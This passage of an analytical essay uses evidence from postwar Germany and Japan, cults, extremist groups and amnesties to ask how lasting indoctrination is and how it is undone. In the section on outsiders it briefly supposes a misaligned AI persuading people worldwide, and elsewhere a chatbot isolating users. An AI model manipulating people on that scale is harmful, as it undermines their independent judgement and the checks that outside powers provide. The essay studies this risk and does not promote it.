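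None of these channels makes an attitude permanent. Voth points out that attitudes to homosexuality, smoking and women's work have changed drastically in about forty years. Much of that change happened within families and towns that would otherwise have passed on the old views.

### What terror leaves behind

Force also leaves lasting beliefs, though often not the ones a ruler wants. In 1932–34, Stalin's coercive farm policy and collective punishment of communities starved more than three million people in Ukraine. In *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (2019), Rozenas and Zhukov used eight decades of local evidence to trace how places that suffered more from the famine later behaved towards Moscow.

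Those places were more loyal than others while Moscow could credibly threaten to punish opposition. Once the threat had receded, they became more opposed to Moscow than comparable places. We would expect this if much of the earlier loyalty was preference falsification.

This somewhat supports the view that power won by persuasion is harder to undo. Converts may want a fallen regime back, while the families of its victims are more likely to resist its return. But fear can postpone that resistance for decades, as it did in Ukraine, which the Soviet state governed for more than half a century after the famine.

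### The trouble with comparing places

Much of this evidence comes from comparing places, and the economist Morgan Kelly has argued that such comparisons often make chance patterns look like lasting effects. Neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, so a map of something in the past can look like a map of something today even if the two are unrelated. Kelly's *The standard errors of persistence* showed that tests of statistical significance can be badly wrong in such cases.

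Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, illustrate the problem with 250 imaginary towns. They generated "historical" and "modern" values for the towns independently of each other, but made nearby towns similar in each set. By chance alone, the estimated effect should exceed twice its standard error, the usual test, in only about 5% of cases. It did so in 38%, and exceeded four times its standard error in 8%.

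The reason is that 250 towns that copy their neighbours contain much less information than 250 independent ones. In this example, the resemblance made the variance of an average about 20.5 times larger than it would otherwise be. For estimating an average, the towns are therefore worth only about

250 / 20.5 ≈ 12 independent towns

An ordinary significance test that treats them as 250 separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

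Conley and Kelly then took a leading result from each of 30 published studies of historical persistence. After they adjusted for broad geographical trends and similarities between neighbouring places, only two results remained significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%. The 30 studies included an earlier one by Voigtländer and Voth that linked medieval pogroms to Nazi-era antisemitism. Kelly applied simpler checks to 25 studies in *Understanding Persistence*, and the estimated effects typically shrank by more than half.

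Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to disprove particular studies, and that a result can lose significance even when the effect is real. They write of history's influence in general that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

Voth's own work is among the studies under attack. He accepts that researchers in the field often misattribute causes, or try many analyses until one gives a significant result, but maintains that persistence is real. He thinks some studies are much more believable than others. It is hard to see how technology in 1000 BC could determine incomes today, particularly where other peoples have since moved in. Attitudes have a more familiar way of persisting, because parents teach their children. That is a good reason to find a link between past and present attitudes plausible before looking at the data, but it doesn't solve the statistical problem that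 neighbouring towns aren't independent.

The objection affects some of the German findings more than others. The excess among people born in the 1930s comes from comparing generations across the country, so a resemblance between neighbouring towns can't easily produce it. That estimate is also about five times its standard error. The claim that indoctrination worked better in places with an antisemitic past is less secure, because its estimate is only about 2.4 times its standard error, and in Conley and Kelly's imaginary towns the ratio had to reach 4.4 to be convincing. Voigtländer and Voth allowed for similarities among people in the same municipality, but Conley and Kelly consider such small groups unreliable because neighbouring groups resemble each other too.

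Rozenas and Zhukov also compare places, so the same question applies to their results. Events that affected whole regions differently over those eight decades might explain why the same communities were more loyal to Moscow in one period and less loyal in another, but a fixed regional leaning towards or against Moscow would not.

### Regimes that fell before the beliefs did

The 1930s generation made up about 17% of Voigtländer and Voth's sample. If 5.8% of that generation were committed antisemites who would not otherwise have been, they made up about 1% of the whole sample. This understates the harm, because the strict definition of a committed antisemite leaves out people with milder prejudices. Even so, roughly nine in ten of the generation that the Nazis tried hardest to indoctrinate did not hold consistently extreme views when researchers questioned them half a century later.

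The Nazi regime had been gone for 51 years at the time of the first survey and 61 at the time of the second. The Allies did not have to change German schoolchildren's beliefs before they could defeat the regime's armies. East Germany's government collapsed within months of the first large marches, but many of its citizens kept their views about the state. Both countries had new governments long before the old beliefs faded.

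Outside forces made the Nazi and East German regimes easier to undo. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi state, and East Germans had a larger and richer German democracy to join. A persuader without such rivals might keep power for as long as people believed in him, so how long beliefs last would matter much more.

How long a regime controls the schools also matters. The Nazis controlled them for twelve years, so most adults in 1945 had grown up before Nazi rule, and children born a few years later were never taught under it. Communist rule in East Germany lasted nearly four times as long, and it most affected the beliefs of those who had lived under it longest. After sixty years of such rule, few living people would have gone to school under any other government.

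## Undoing indoctrination in occupied Germany and Japan

After the Second World War, the Allies occupied Germany and Japan and tried to change what people believed as well as who governed them. These were among the largest attempts in history to undo indoctrination. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies, but many of the people the Allies had removed soon returned to office.

### Twenty million questionnaires

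The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each ran a zone of Germany. They called their purge of Nazis denazification, and its main tool was a questionnaire, the *Fragebogen*. Anyone who wanted a responsible public post or a leading job in private business had to complete one. The American version of May 1945 had 131 questions on subjects such as education, military service and membership of Nazi organisations, and officials checked the answers against captured party records. According to *Everyday Denazification in Postwar Germany* (Dack, 2023), more than 20 million people, nearly a third of the population, completed at least one form.

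In March 1946 a new law handed the work in the American zone to German tribunals, which sorted people into five categories:

- Major offenders faced the heaviest penalties, including long imprisonment.
- Offenders, such as activists and profiteers, faced up to ten years in prison.
- Lesser offenders went on probation for two or three years.
- Followers usually paid a fine and might face limits on their work or travel.
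- Exonerated persons received no penalty.

The tribunals had about 900,000 cases and looked for ways to process them faster. They put more than 90% of people outside the serious categories. They also accepted character statements from acquaintances, which Germans nicknamed *Persilscheine* after a laundry detergent. Party members born after 1919 were exempt unless their crimes were serious, on the grounds that the regime had brainwashed them.

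Some officials barely pretended to cooperate. The working paper *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) describes the Bavarian district of Wolfratshausen, where 8,000 of the 40,000 inhabitants had been party members. The district head and his associate stamped every questionnaire "nothing prejudicial known".

Across all zones, the authorities punished about two million people. But by 1948 more than 80% of the civil servants the Americans had dismissed were back at work. West Germany passed amnesties in 1949 and 1954. In Bavaria in 1951, former Nazis made up 94% of judges and prosecutors and 77% of finance ministry employees. Hans Globke, who had written a legal commentary on the Nazi race laws, became Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's chief of staff.

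Denazification largely failed to keep Nazis out of office, but Dack thinks this is the wrong test of its success. In *Purging Nazism from German Society* (2023), he argues that the occupiers' questionnaire made millions of people spend hours explaining that they had never really supported Hitler. Their answers were often contrived, but writing them gave people practice in talking about themselves as non-Nazis and helped make Nazism unrespectable. This is preference falsification working against the old regime, since a former believer who hides his views to keep his job also makes them harder for younger people to pick up. However, Dack's evidence comes from thousands of these forms, and people who needed work had every reason to write what the occupiers wanted, so the forms can't show how many of them changed their minds.

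### What Germans told the pollsters

The American military government began polling Germans in October 1945. It repeatedly asked whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out. The figures below come from German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)*.

| | Good idea, badly carried out | Bad idea |
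|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | 53% | 41% |
| July 1946 | 42% | 48% |
| August 1947 | 55% | 35% |

The first surveys had samples of only about 330 to 470 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly five points, so opinion may have been the same in August 1947 as in November 1945. The later samples were much larger, and the rise of 13 points after July 1946 is too big to be chance. After more than two years of occupation, the Americans had not reduced the share who thought Nazism a good idea.

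Germans may have answered differently because the interviewers worked for an occupying army. In November 1948 the polling unit tested this in West Berlin by sending out one team in the military government's name and another in a German institute's name. The two teams' results differed more than usual on some questions, including those about Nazism, and the unit's head suggested allowing for an error of about ten points. Subtracting ten points from the August 1947 result still leaves 45% of people who thought Nazism a good idea.

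Many of the Germans who tended to excuse Nazism may not have had the war or the murder of the Jews in mind. In July 1947, 70% of those who tended to excuse it said they would choose economic security over individual liberty, so some were probably remembering jobs and order. People under 30 were the age group most favourable to Nazism, at 68%, and the tribunals had exempted most of them from denazification.

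Antisemitism also outlasted the occupation. American surveys in 1946 classed almost 40% of Germans as antisemites, and Voigtländer and Voth cite German surveys that put the figure at about a third from the early 1950s into the 1970s. In the 1950s a quarter of Germans still thought highly of Hitler. But comparative studies in the 1960s found anti-Jewish views about as common in England and France. If those studies are right, Germans by then may have been no more prejudiced than people who hadn't grown up under Nazi rule, and undoing Nazi indoctrination could not be expected to achieve more than that.

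### Comparing the occupation zones

The Allies ran denazification differently. The Americans investigated a huge number of people and often punished minor Nazis quickly while the most serious cases waited. The British concentrated on powerful Nazis. The Soviets removed senior officials, especially judges, but encouraged ordinary Nazi Party members to join the communists. Voigtländer and Voth compared antisemitism in the former zones using the 1996 and 2006 surveys.

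| Former zone | Committed antisemites | Difference from the share that votes in 1890–1933 would predict |
|---|---|---|
| French | 7.6% | 2.9 points higher |
| American | 6.7% | 1.9 points higher |
| British | 3.9% | 0.6 points lower |
| Soviet | 3.0% | 1.7 points lower |

They conclude that the American programme failed because it seemed unfair and caused resentment, while the more limited British one won public support. In the American zone, German approval of denazification fell from 57% in 1946 to 17% in 1949.

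The Soviet zone spent another forty years under communism, so the most useful comparison is between the American and British zones. Voigtländer and Voth also compared only towns within 100 km of the border between them. After they adjusted for Nazi votes in the 1920s or 1930s, people on the British side scored 0.35 to 0.38 points lower on the seven-point scale of antisemitism, about three times the standard error. When they adjusted instead for votes for antisemitic parties before 1914, the difference was only 0.13 points, less than its standard error. This second analysis had about a third fewer respondents because those parties did not run everywhere, which may partly explain the smaller difference.

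This design gives only weak support for the claim that occupation policy caused the difference. The Allies did not assign towns to zones at random, and past votes are a rough guide to what people believed in 1945. Scores also varied much more within zones than between them. Within American-controlled Bavaria, average scores ranged from 2.52 in Middle Franconia to 4.61 in Lower Bavaria, the lowest and highest of any prefecture. Historians of the French zone describe its programme as more consistent and more attentive to individuals than the American one. If fairness were what mattered, the French zone should have done well, but it did worst, although the sample includes few towns there. Conley and Kelly's warning about neighbouring places is especially relevant here because the whole comparison rests on four large regions.

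Schooling could also explain differences between the occupation zones. Voigtländer and Voth argue that policy was broadly similar across West Germany after 1949, but each state runs its own schools, and most western states lay within a single zone. The effects of decades of different teaching could therefore be mistaken for effects of the occupation.

In *Learning from the Past*, Braghieri and Eichmeyer (2024) tested how much school lessons about a dictatorship affect students' later political views. In the state of Lower Saxony, students who finished school in 2011 and 2012 studied communist East Germany in their last two years. Those who finished in the two years before or after studied the Nazi regime instead. About twelve years later, the researchers surveyed more than 2,000 of these former students. Support for far-left ideology was 0.10 standard deviations lower among those who had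 studied East Germany. If views follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the range to about the 46th percentile.

Missing these later lessons on Nazism did not detectably increase support for far-right ideology on average, but it did in regions where the far-right party AfD was stronger. All the students had already studied Nazism when they were younger, so the result measures only the effect of extra teaching. A few months of lessons can have a small effect that lasts a decade, and they seem to matter most where local opinion leans towards the far right. Nazi schooling, by contrast, appears to have worked best where local opinion already agreed with it.

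### The purge and reforms in Japan

The occupation of Japan was almost entirely American and lasted until April 1952. General Douglas MacArthur ran it through the existing Japanese ministries. From 1946 his administration barred about 200,000 people from public life, most of them former military officers. As in Germany, the purge did not last, and nearly all of those barred were free to return by the end of the occupation. Nobusuke Kishi, a wartime minister whom the Americans had jailed for three years as a suspected war criminal, became prime minister in 1957.

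The occupiers quickly changed what schools taught. In the autumn of 1945 Japanese pupils inked over the militarist passages in their textbooks. At the end of the year the Americans suspended all lessons in morals, history and geography. History lessons resumed in late 1946 with a new textbook that began with archaeology, where the old ones had begun with the emperors' descent from the gods.

In February 1946 MacArthur rejected the Japanese government's ideas for a revised constitution as too timid, and his staff wrote a draft in about a week. Japan's parliament debated, amended and passed it, and it took effect in May 1947. The new constitution made the people sovereign, guaranteed equality of the sexes and renounced war.

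MacArthur kept Emperor Hirohito, in whose name Japan had fought, on the throne. He warned Washington that putting Hirohito on trial could provoke so much resistance that he would need a million troops. On 1 January 1946 Hirohito publicly denied that he was a living god, and the new constitution made him a symbol of the state with no power to govern. The old regime had taught Japanese people to be loyal to the emperor, and the occupiers used that loyalty to make the new order acceptable. This probably made the reforms easier to carry out, but critics argue that it also helped Japanese people avoid asking who had been responsible for the war.

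Japan's constitution has gone more than 75 years without an amendment, although the conservatives who governed for most of that time wanted to revise it. Many voters had clearly come to value it, but the occupiers had also made it hard to change, because an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each house and a majority in a referendum.

### Why the reforms lasted

Total defeat ended both regimes, stopped their propaganda and discredited their promises of victory. But defeat alone can't explain why the indoctrination was undone, because in November 1945, with their cities in ruins, half the Germans in the American zone still thought Nazism was a good idea. After Germany lost the First World War, many nationalists blamed Jews and socialists for the defeat. The Allies stayed in 1945 partly to avoid repeating what had followed that war.

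Prosperity is the most common alternative explanation. People who are doing well have less reason to want a dictator back, and both economies grew very fast in the 1950s and 1960s. But in the early German polls, approval of Nazism did not closely follow living standards. It was lowest in July 1946, only three months after a cut in food rations. Antisemitism seems to have changed little during the boom. Prosperity may have done more to make Germans content with democracy than to change what they thought of Jews.

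Generational replacement can't explain the early years. The youngest adults were the most favourable to Nazism, so as older people died, average opinion should at first have moved towards it. Replacement became important only once people schooled after 1945 had grown up, and it fits the long decline in antisemitism better than it fits the rapid success of democracy.

The Cold War both hindered and helped the effort to undo indoctrination. It led the Americans to end the purges early, because they wanted West Germany and Japan as allies. But it also gave former Nazis a place in the new order, since they could go on hating communism while supporting a democratic government. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey on the Choice between National Socialism and Communism (1946–49)* reports that in 1946 about 15% of Germans polled by the Americans said they would rather live under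 National Socialism than communism. By February 1949, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, 40% did. The increase probably reflects growing fear of the Soviet Union more than a revival of Nazism.

There is little evidence that re-education itself worked. The Americans made many Germans attend films about the concentration camps but could not make them watch. They opened information centres in almost every major city, but only 4% of people in their zone had ever been inside one. New schoolbooks and a free press reached far more people, but no comparable region went without them, so their effect is hard to measure. The Lower Saxony results make it plausible that years of such teaching gradually changed people's views. Most likely, defeat and occupation removed the rulers and kept them from returning, and prosperity, schools and the passing of generations then weakened the indoctrination over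 several decades.

### When nobody stands outside

Outsiders whom the old regimes had never persuaded had full control of both countries. American officials had not grown up with Nazi schoolbooks or the cult of the emperor, and they did not need German or Japanese votes. By July 1946 the US Army controlled 37 newspapers, six radio stations and 642 cinemas in Germany. It could close a newspaper or dismiss a judge, no matter how popular they were.

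When the Americans handed the denazification tribunals over to the Germans, German staff had to judge their own neighbours, many of whom opposed the whole process, and the purge soon became lenient. Democracy survived the leniency, but foreign troops were still in the country and the Nazi party was still illegal.

If a persuader won over every powerful country, no country strong enough to do what the Allies did would be left outside its influence. No past ruler has come close to this. A misaligned AI that talked to people everywhere might come closer, but it would have to win over rival countries that were watching each other for signs of weakness.

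Without outsiders, undoing indoctrination would depend on people inside the country who had never been persuaded. Nazi Germany had many of them. Voigtländer and Voth found that in the cities where left-wing parties had been strongest, people born in the 1920s and 1930s were not detectably more antisemitic than others. In April 1945 a German opponent of the Nazis saved the party's membership files from destruction, which later allowed the Allies to check people's questionnaire answers. In the 1960s German prosecutors and students forced the country to look again at officials whom the tribunals had let off. But the prosecutors and students had free courts and a free press, and the Nazis' opponents inside Germany had never managed to overthrow them.

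## What holds recruits in a movement and how they leave

After 1945 former Nazis had no party to return to, because the Allies had dissolved it. Most movements, though, still exist when members begin to have doubts, and their leaders can try to stop those members from leaving. If members usually drift away anyway, power that depends on recruits should be fairly easy to undo. Some of the best evidence comes from the new religious movements of the 1970s, whose critics believed that members could rarely leave without help.

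### How many leave unaided

The Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, alarmed many Western parents whose grown-up children gave up careers to sell flowers in the street and agreed to marry strangers. The press called this brainwashing. To find out how powerful the church's methods were, the sociologist Eileen Barker tracked more than a thousand people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) recounts in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90% of them did not join, and most who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book, reported that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

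By these figures the church kept about 40% of its recruits for two years. If they left at a constant rate, it lost about 3.7% of them each month and half of them within 18 months. A movement with losses like this stops growing once departures match arrivals, when

number of members = new recruits per month / share who leave each month

A church that gained ten recruits a month and lost 3.7% of its members each month would level off at about 270 members (10 / 0.037). Halving the departure rate would double its size. High turnover helps explain why Barker found fewer than 150 members in Britain when the public imagined tens of thousands.

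An American study had similar results. Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, followed 104 people through a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and only 9% joined.

Critics of the church argue that the 4% of visitors who became full-time members in Barker's study is a high proportion. By comparison, only about 1% of people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward, and those who did went home to their families and jobs. The London workshops may also have been milder than the church's camp at Boonville in California, where recruiters were more systematic and often hid who they were. Even so, Barker's figures rule out the idea that the church's methods were irresistible or irreversible. Barker also reports that a large majority of the first children raised in the church have since left it, so even a religious upbringing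 did not reliably keep people in.

### Leaving violent groups

Violent extremist groups do not give researchers lists of their members, so nobody has a count like Barker's for them, and most research relies on interviews and memoirs. For *Why They Leave* (2017), Mary Beth Altier and colleagues studied 87 autobiographical accounts and found that people more often cited something that drove them out of a terrorist group than something that drew them to another life. Common complaints included disappointment with the group's strategy, quarrels with leaders or comrades, and exhaustion. Giving up the ideology was not the most common reason for leaving.

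People who write memoirs are unusual and may tidy up their motives afterwards, but the finding fits what other interviewers have heard. It also separates disengagement, when someone stops taking part, from deradicalisation, when he stops believing. A movement loses a fighter's labour as soon as he disengages, even if he keeps his beliefs for life.

Several countries run programmes to help people leave extremist movements. EXIT-Deutschland, which began working with German neo-Nazis in 2000, has reported that only about 3% of the people it helped went back. That figure alone doesn't show how much the programme helped, because people usually approach such programmes when they already want to get out. Suppose 6 of every 100 equally motivated people would have returned without help. The programme would then have prevented three relapses per 100 participants, which is worthwhile but a much smaller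 effect than "97% success" suggests.

Few evaluations of exit programs have the comparison group needed to measure the programs' effect. Officials are reluctant to refuse help at random to people who might become violent. Relapse is also hard to observe, since someone who rejoins quietly and avoids arrest counts as a success. Existing evaluations can show that many people left and stayed out, and participants can explain what they found useful, such as new housing or protection from former comrades.

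### The fight over deprogramming

From the mid-1970s, some parents tried to get their children out of new religions by force. They paid "deprogrammers", sometimes tens of thousands of dollars, to kidnap their adult children and argue with them behind locked doors until they gave up their faith. In Britain, core members of FAIR, an organisation that advised worried families, took part in deprogramming. In 1987 a court convicted one of its committee members of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist.

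The American psychologist Margaret Singer supplied much of the theory behind the claim that converts could not free themselves. She had studied prisoners whom China held during the Korean War, and she argued that some new religions used similar methods of "thought reform" without imprisoning anyone. In her account, a group hides its real purpose from recruits, controls their time and surroundings, and makes them feel powerless. It then rewards new behaviour, punishes old habits, and teaches recruits that any doubts they have are their own fault.

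In the 1980s Singer chaired a task force on deceptive persuasion for the American Psychological Association (APA). In May 1987 an APA board rejected the task force's report for lacking scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, so it did not rule out thought reform, although opponents of Singer's theory have often cited the rejection as a refutation.

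Defenders of deprogramming argued that a convert who never hears the other side can't make a free choice, especially if recruiters lied to him about who they were. Some former members were grateful to their deprogrammers, and one, Steven Hassan, became a well-known critic of the Unification Church. Opponents replied that parents had no right to imprison adults for their beliefs. Barker adds that people often escaped and went back to the movement "more fanatical than before", no longer trusting their parents.

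Jason Scott's case did much to end the practice in the United States. In January 1991 the deprogrammer Rick Ross and his helpers seized Scott, an 18-year-old member of a Pentecostal church near Seattle, at his mother's request. After five days Scott pretended to have lost his faith, and escaped when they took him out to celebrate. A criminal jury acquitted Ross of unlawful imprisonment, but in 1995 a civil jury awarded Scott nearly $5 million in damages from Ross, his helpers and the Cult Awareness Network, whose volunteer had referred his mother to Ross. The network went bankrupt the next year.

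Scott's escape also shows why a deprogrammer can't easily tell whether he has succeeded. A prisoner who wants to go home has a strong motive to pretend he has changed his mind, so his renunciation may be no more sincere than a conversion under threat. Deprogrammers' claimed success rates are also hard to interpret because most converts to the Unification Church would have left within two years anyway.

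Counsellors in the West have largely replaced abduction with voluntary meetings that the member can leave at any time. They help relatives stay in touch without constant argument, and offer the member information that the group has withheld. Controlled comparisons are lacking here too, but voluntary counselling at least avoids destroying family ties that a doubter might need later.

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki took a middle position in the dispute. He thought intense indoctrination mattered less for recruiting people than for making it hard for them to leave. His view is compatible with Barker's figures, since a group could fail to recruit nine visitors in ten and still make leaving hard for the few who stayed for years.

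### When a prophecy fails

Long-standing members are hard to win back, so one might expect them to keep believing even after events prove their leader wrong. The most famous evidence for this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Flying saucers were supposed to rescue her followers before it came.

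Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin announced a new message that the group's goodness had persuaded God to spare the world. According to the book, her committed followers then believed more firmly than ever and began seeking converts, which they had previously avoided. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and try to reconcile them. New converts would reassure the believers that they were right.

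Thomas Kelly disputes almost every part of this account in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025). He used Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time to show that the group had been seeking converts for months before the flood date. Martin's chief followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, had sent out announcements, planned a book and tried to win over visiting teenagers. After the prophecy failed, the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings promotes the failed prophecy.

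The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers thought that Riecken had special spiritual standing, and he encouraged this belief. On the night the prophecy failed, he criticised Martin's first explanation, walked out, then came back and said his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message that the book presents as evidence of persistent faith only after he returned. Another observer invented a mystical dream about a flood, which the group took as independent confirmation.

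Kelly accepts that members acted for several days as if the prophecy were still true. He also found that Martin and the Laugheads kept their wider belief in alien contact and went on to study psychic messages together in Latin America. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objected that Kelly should have paid more attention to how their commitment to UFOs deepened even though the prophecy had failed. Gulyas did not think the flaws in one study undermined the theory of cognitive dissonance. A forum reply, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, argued that the psychologists were a good example of cognitive dissonance themselves, since they promoted their theory vigorously after the facts went against it.

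Gulyas and Kelly mostly describe different beliefs. The belief that could be tested on a particular date collapsed, along with the organisation. The belief in aliens, which the leaders had held before they met and which no single night could disprove, survived. Other research on failed prophecies has similar findings. A Baha'i group that wrongly predicted a catastrophe lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses found fewer converts after their predictions failed. Some movements survive such failures, but Kelly argues that scholars overestimate how many, because surviving groups are easier to study than those that have disappeared.

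A persuader whose authority depends on promises people can check is therefore more likely to lose it than *When Prophecy Fails* suggests. One who makes only vague promises is safer, and his disappointed followers may still be ready to believe the next person who says similar things.

### The pull of what people have already given up

Charles Laughead had lost his job at a university health centre because of his preaching. When Riecken pretended to need reassurance on the night of the failed prophecy, Laughead told him, "I've cut every bridge," and "I can't afford to doubt." This resembles the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already put money, effort or time into it. Past investments should not affect the decision, because continuing does not recover them.

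In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether people who pay more for a theatre season ticket attend more plays. Sixty people who came to buy one at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the normal price of $15 or to get a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, and the discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, differences small enough to be chance. Even the earlier gap was statistically significant only because Arkes and Blumer had predicted its direction. If paying more did make people attend more often, the effect faded within a season.

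Their imaginary cases produced larger differences. They asked students whether an airline should spend $1 million on developing a plane that radar couldn't detect, although a rival already sold a better one. Of those told that the company had already spent the other $9 million of the project's budget, 41 out of 48 said yes. Of those told that it had spent nothing, 10 out of 60 did. In another experiment, students told that most of the money had been spent put the plane's chance of success at 41%, compared with 34% among the others. A recruit who has given up a great deal may likewise come to think his cause more likely to win.

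Arkes and Blumer explain the effect partly by prospect theory, a theory of how people judge gains and losses. It holds that each additional loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its size. A newcomer who loses 21 units feels a pain of √21, or about 4.6. A long-standing member who has already lost 100 units feels a pain of 10, and losing another 21 raises it to √121, or 11. The same loss adds only 1 unit of pain for him, so he will take risks for the movement that the newcomer would refuse. But this is true only while he still feels the old losses. Once he has come to terms with them, a new loss hurts him as much as it would hurt the newcomer.

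People may hold on still more stubbornly to a choice they made themselves. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play the part of a manager investing company money. Those responsible for an earlier decision that had gone badly put more money into it than those whose decision had gone well. This is called escalation of commitment, and it has not held up well when others have looked for it:

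- Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no sign of it among 365 participants, who simply invested more in the more promising projects.
- FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result.
- *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

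Related experiments have replicated somewhat better. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* used 659 participants to repeat three older tests of whether people dislike wasting what they have spent. Two of the three effects appeared again but were smaller than in the original tests.

Recruits mostly invest time and effort, and the evidence for a sunk cost effect is thinner for these than for money. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments* reports one researcher's three failed attempts to reproduce the effect from effort alone. Chambers (2023), in *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker*, describes another replication that left it unclear whether the effect is weaker for time than for money. Experimenters can't ask people to give up a career or a marriage, so the effect could be stronger in real movements. But people can overcome it even there,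 since most of those who gave up ordinary lives for the Unification Church later left.

### Crimes, secrets and lost friends

Members might stop being swayed by sunk costs if they thought clearly about them, but clear thinking can't remove the real dangers that also keep people in. The most serious is complicity in a crime, since someone who has killed for a movement may face prison or revenge if he leaves. Complicity may also hold him psychologically, because admitting that the cause was wrong would mean admitting that he had killed for nothing. *Wronging past rights* (2019) suggests that people who persist in immoral and probably futile actions often do so because of what they have already invested.

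The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group led by Joseph Kony, deliberately used complicity to hold recruits. From the late 1980s it abducted tens of thousands of people in northern Uganda, many of them children. Commanders forced some of them to kill neighbours, relatives or captives who had tried to run away. They then told the recruits that their communities would never take them back and that government soldiers would shoot them. A child who believed this saw nowhere else to go, even if he believed nothing else Kony taught.

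Yet many abductees escaped, and most families accepted those who came home. The threat that their families would reject them had been partly a lie, so truthful information could weaken it. The LRA recruited by force, but a movement that recruits by persuasion can bind people in the same way, by asking willing members for a small illegal favour and then for larger ones.

Blackmail can keep people in a movement even if they have committed no crime. In the American self-improvement group NXIVM, women who joined a secret inner circle had to hand over "collateral", such as nude photographs or damaging statements about their families, and the leaders then demanded more. Any member who wanted to leave had to expect the leaders to publish it all. The group began to fall apart in 2017, after several women went to the press, and in 2020 a court sentenced its leader, Keith Raniere, to 120 years in prison.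 Blackmail works only while someone is free to carry out the threat, so arresting the blackmailer and protecting victims' identities can release many people at once.

A member may also stay because everyone he knows belongs. In Galanter's study, the people who joined the Unification Church believed its teachings no more strongly than those who dropped out late in the workshops, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. Only about nine people joined, but the result suggests that friends and relatives outside a group can keep someone from joining even when he shares the beliefs of those who do.

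Life inside the group can then weaken those ties further. Barker found that Unification Church members could hardly discuss doubts with outsiders, whom they saw as satanic, or with one another, because a fellow member might feel obliged to report them. Each doubter could think he was the only one, as in Kuran's model of hidden opposition. Attachment to a chatbot could isolate people in a similar way if it replaced their friends. Someone who has also given up his savings and job for the movement needs a place to live and an income before he can act on his doubts, so offering him a room may help more than arguing with him.

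### Amnesty and its price

Only a government, or whoever else can punish former members, can remove the danger of prosecution. Uganda's Amnesty Act of 2000 pardoned rebels who surrendered and renounced violence. More than 26,000 people used it over roughly the next decade, about half of them from the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA). Many local religious leaders had campaigned for the law because the fighters had often been abducted as children from the leaders' own communities.

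Fighters in the bush had to hear of the offer and believe it. Radio stations broadcast the voices of former fighters, who told their old comrades by name that they had come home safely. In *The Reach of Radio* (2020), Alex Armand and colleagues compared areas with good and poor reception, because the way hills block radio signals has little to do with the fighting. They found that the messages increased defections and reduced deaths. Persuasion had helped bring back recruits, including people the LRA had taken by force.

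The amnesty left people who had killed civilians unpunished. Many returnees also received money and household goods, while their victims often got nothing. An amnesty may also encourage the next rebellion if recruits expect to be pardoned too.

Italy offered something narrower to members of the Red Brigades and other armed groups. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 cut the sentences of those who gave information. Patrizio Peci, who ran the Red Brigades in Turin, cooperated after his arrest in 1980, and his evidence led to dozens of further arrests. The Red Brigades kidnapped and murdered his brother Roberto in 1981, so a safe exit may have to protect a defector's family too. The laws helped to break up the armed groups, but they also allowed Marco Barbone, who had murdered the journalist Walter Tobagi in 1980, to leave prison in 1983. Rewarding prisoners for information also gives them a reason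 to invent it.

Offering support without immunity sacrifices less justice. A government can provide housing, new identities and protection from reprisals even to people it prosecutes. It can also hold trials but punish ordinary members lightly, as the denazification tribunals did.

### Followers and key allies

Ordinary followers matter to a movement mainly in large numbers, so it can lose a few every week and replace them. A general, police chief or finance minister is much harder to replace. He may command other people, know where the money is, and be able to refuse a crucial order. When he defects, others also learn that the leader may be losing. But he usually has more to lose by leaving, because he has given orders that led to crimes and has wealth and status that would end with the regime.

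Thousands of ordinary LRA members went home under the amnesty, but in 2005 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Kony and four of his commanders. Uganda could no longer promise these five men safety, and Kony refused to sign a peace agreement in 2008. The LRA had abducted one of the four commanders, Dominic Ongwen, as a child. He surrendered in 2015, and the court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Pardoning him would have angered many victims, but the warrants gave senior commanders a strong reason to keep fighting.

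A key ally's choice can be put roughly as follows. Let p be his estimate of the chance that the regime falls. If we ignore the privileges he would lose, he has reason to leave when

sentence if he leaves now + risk of reprisals < p × sentence if he stays and the regime falls

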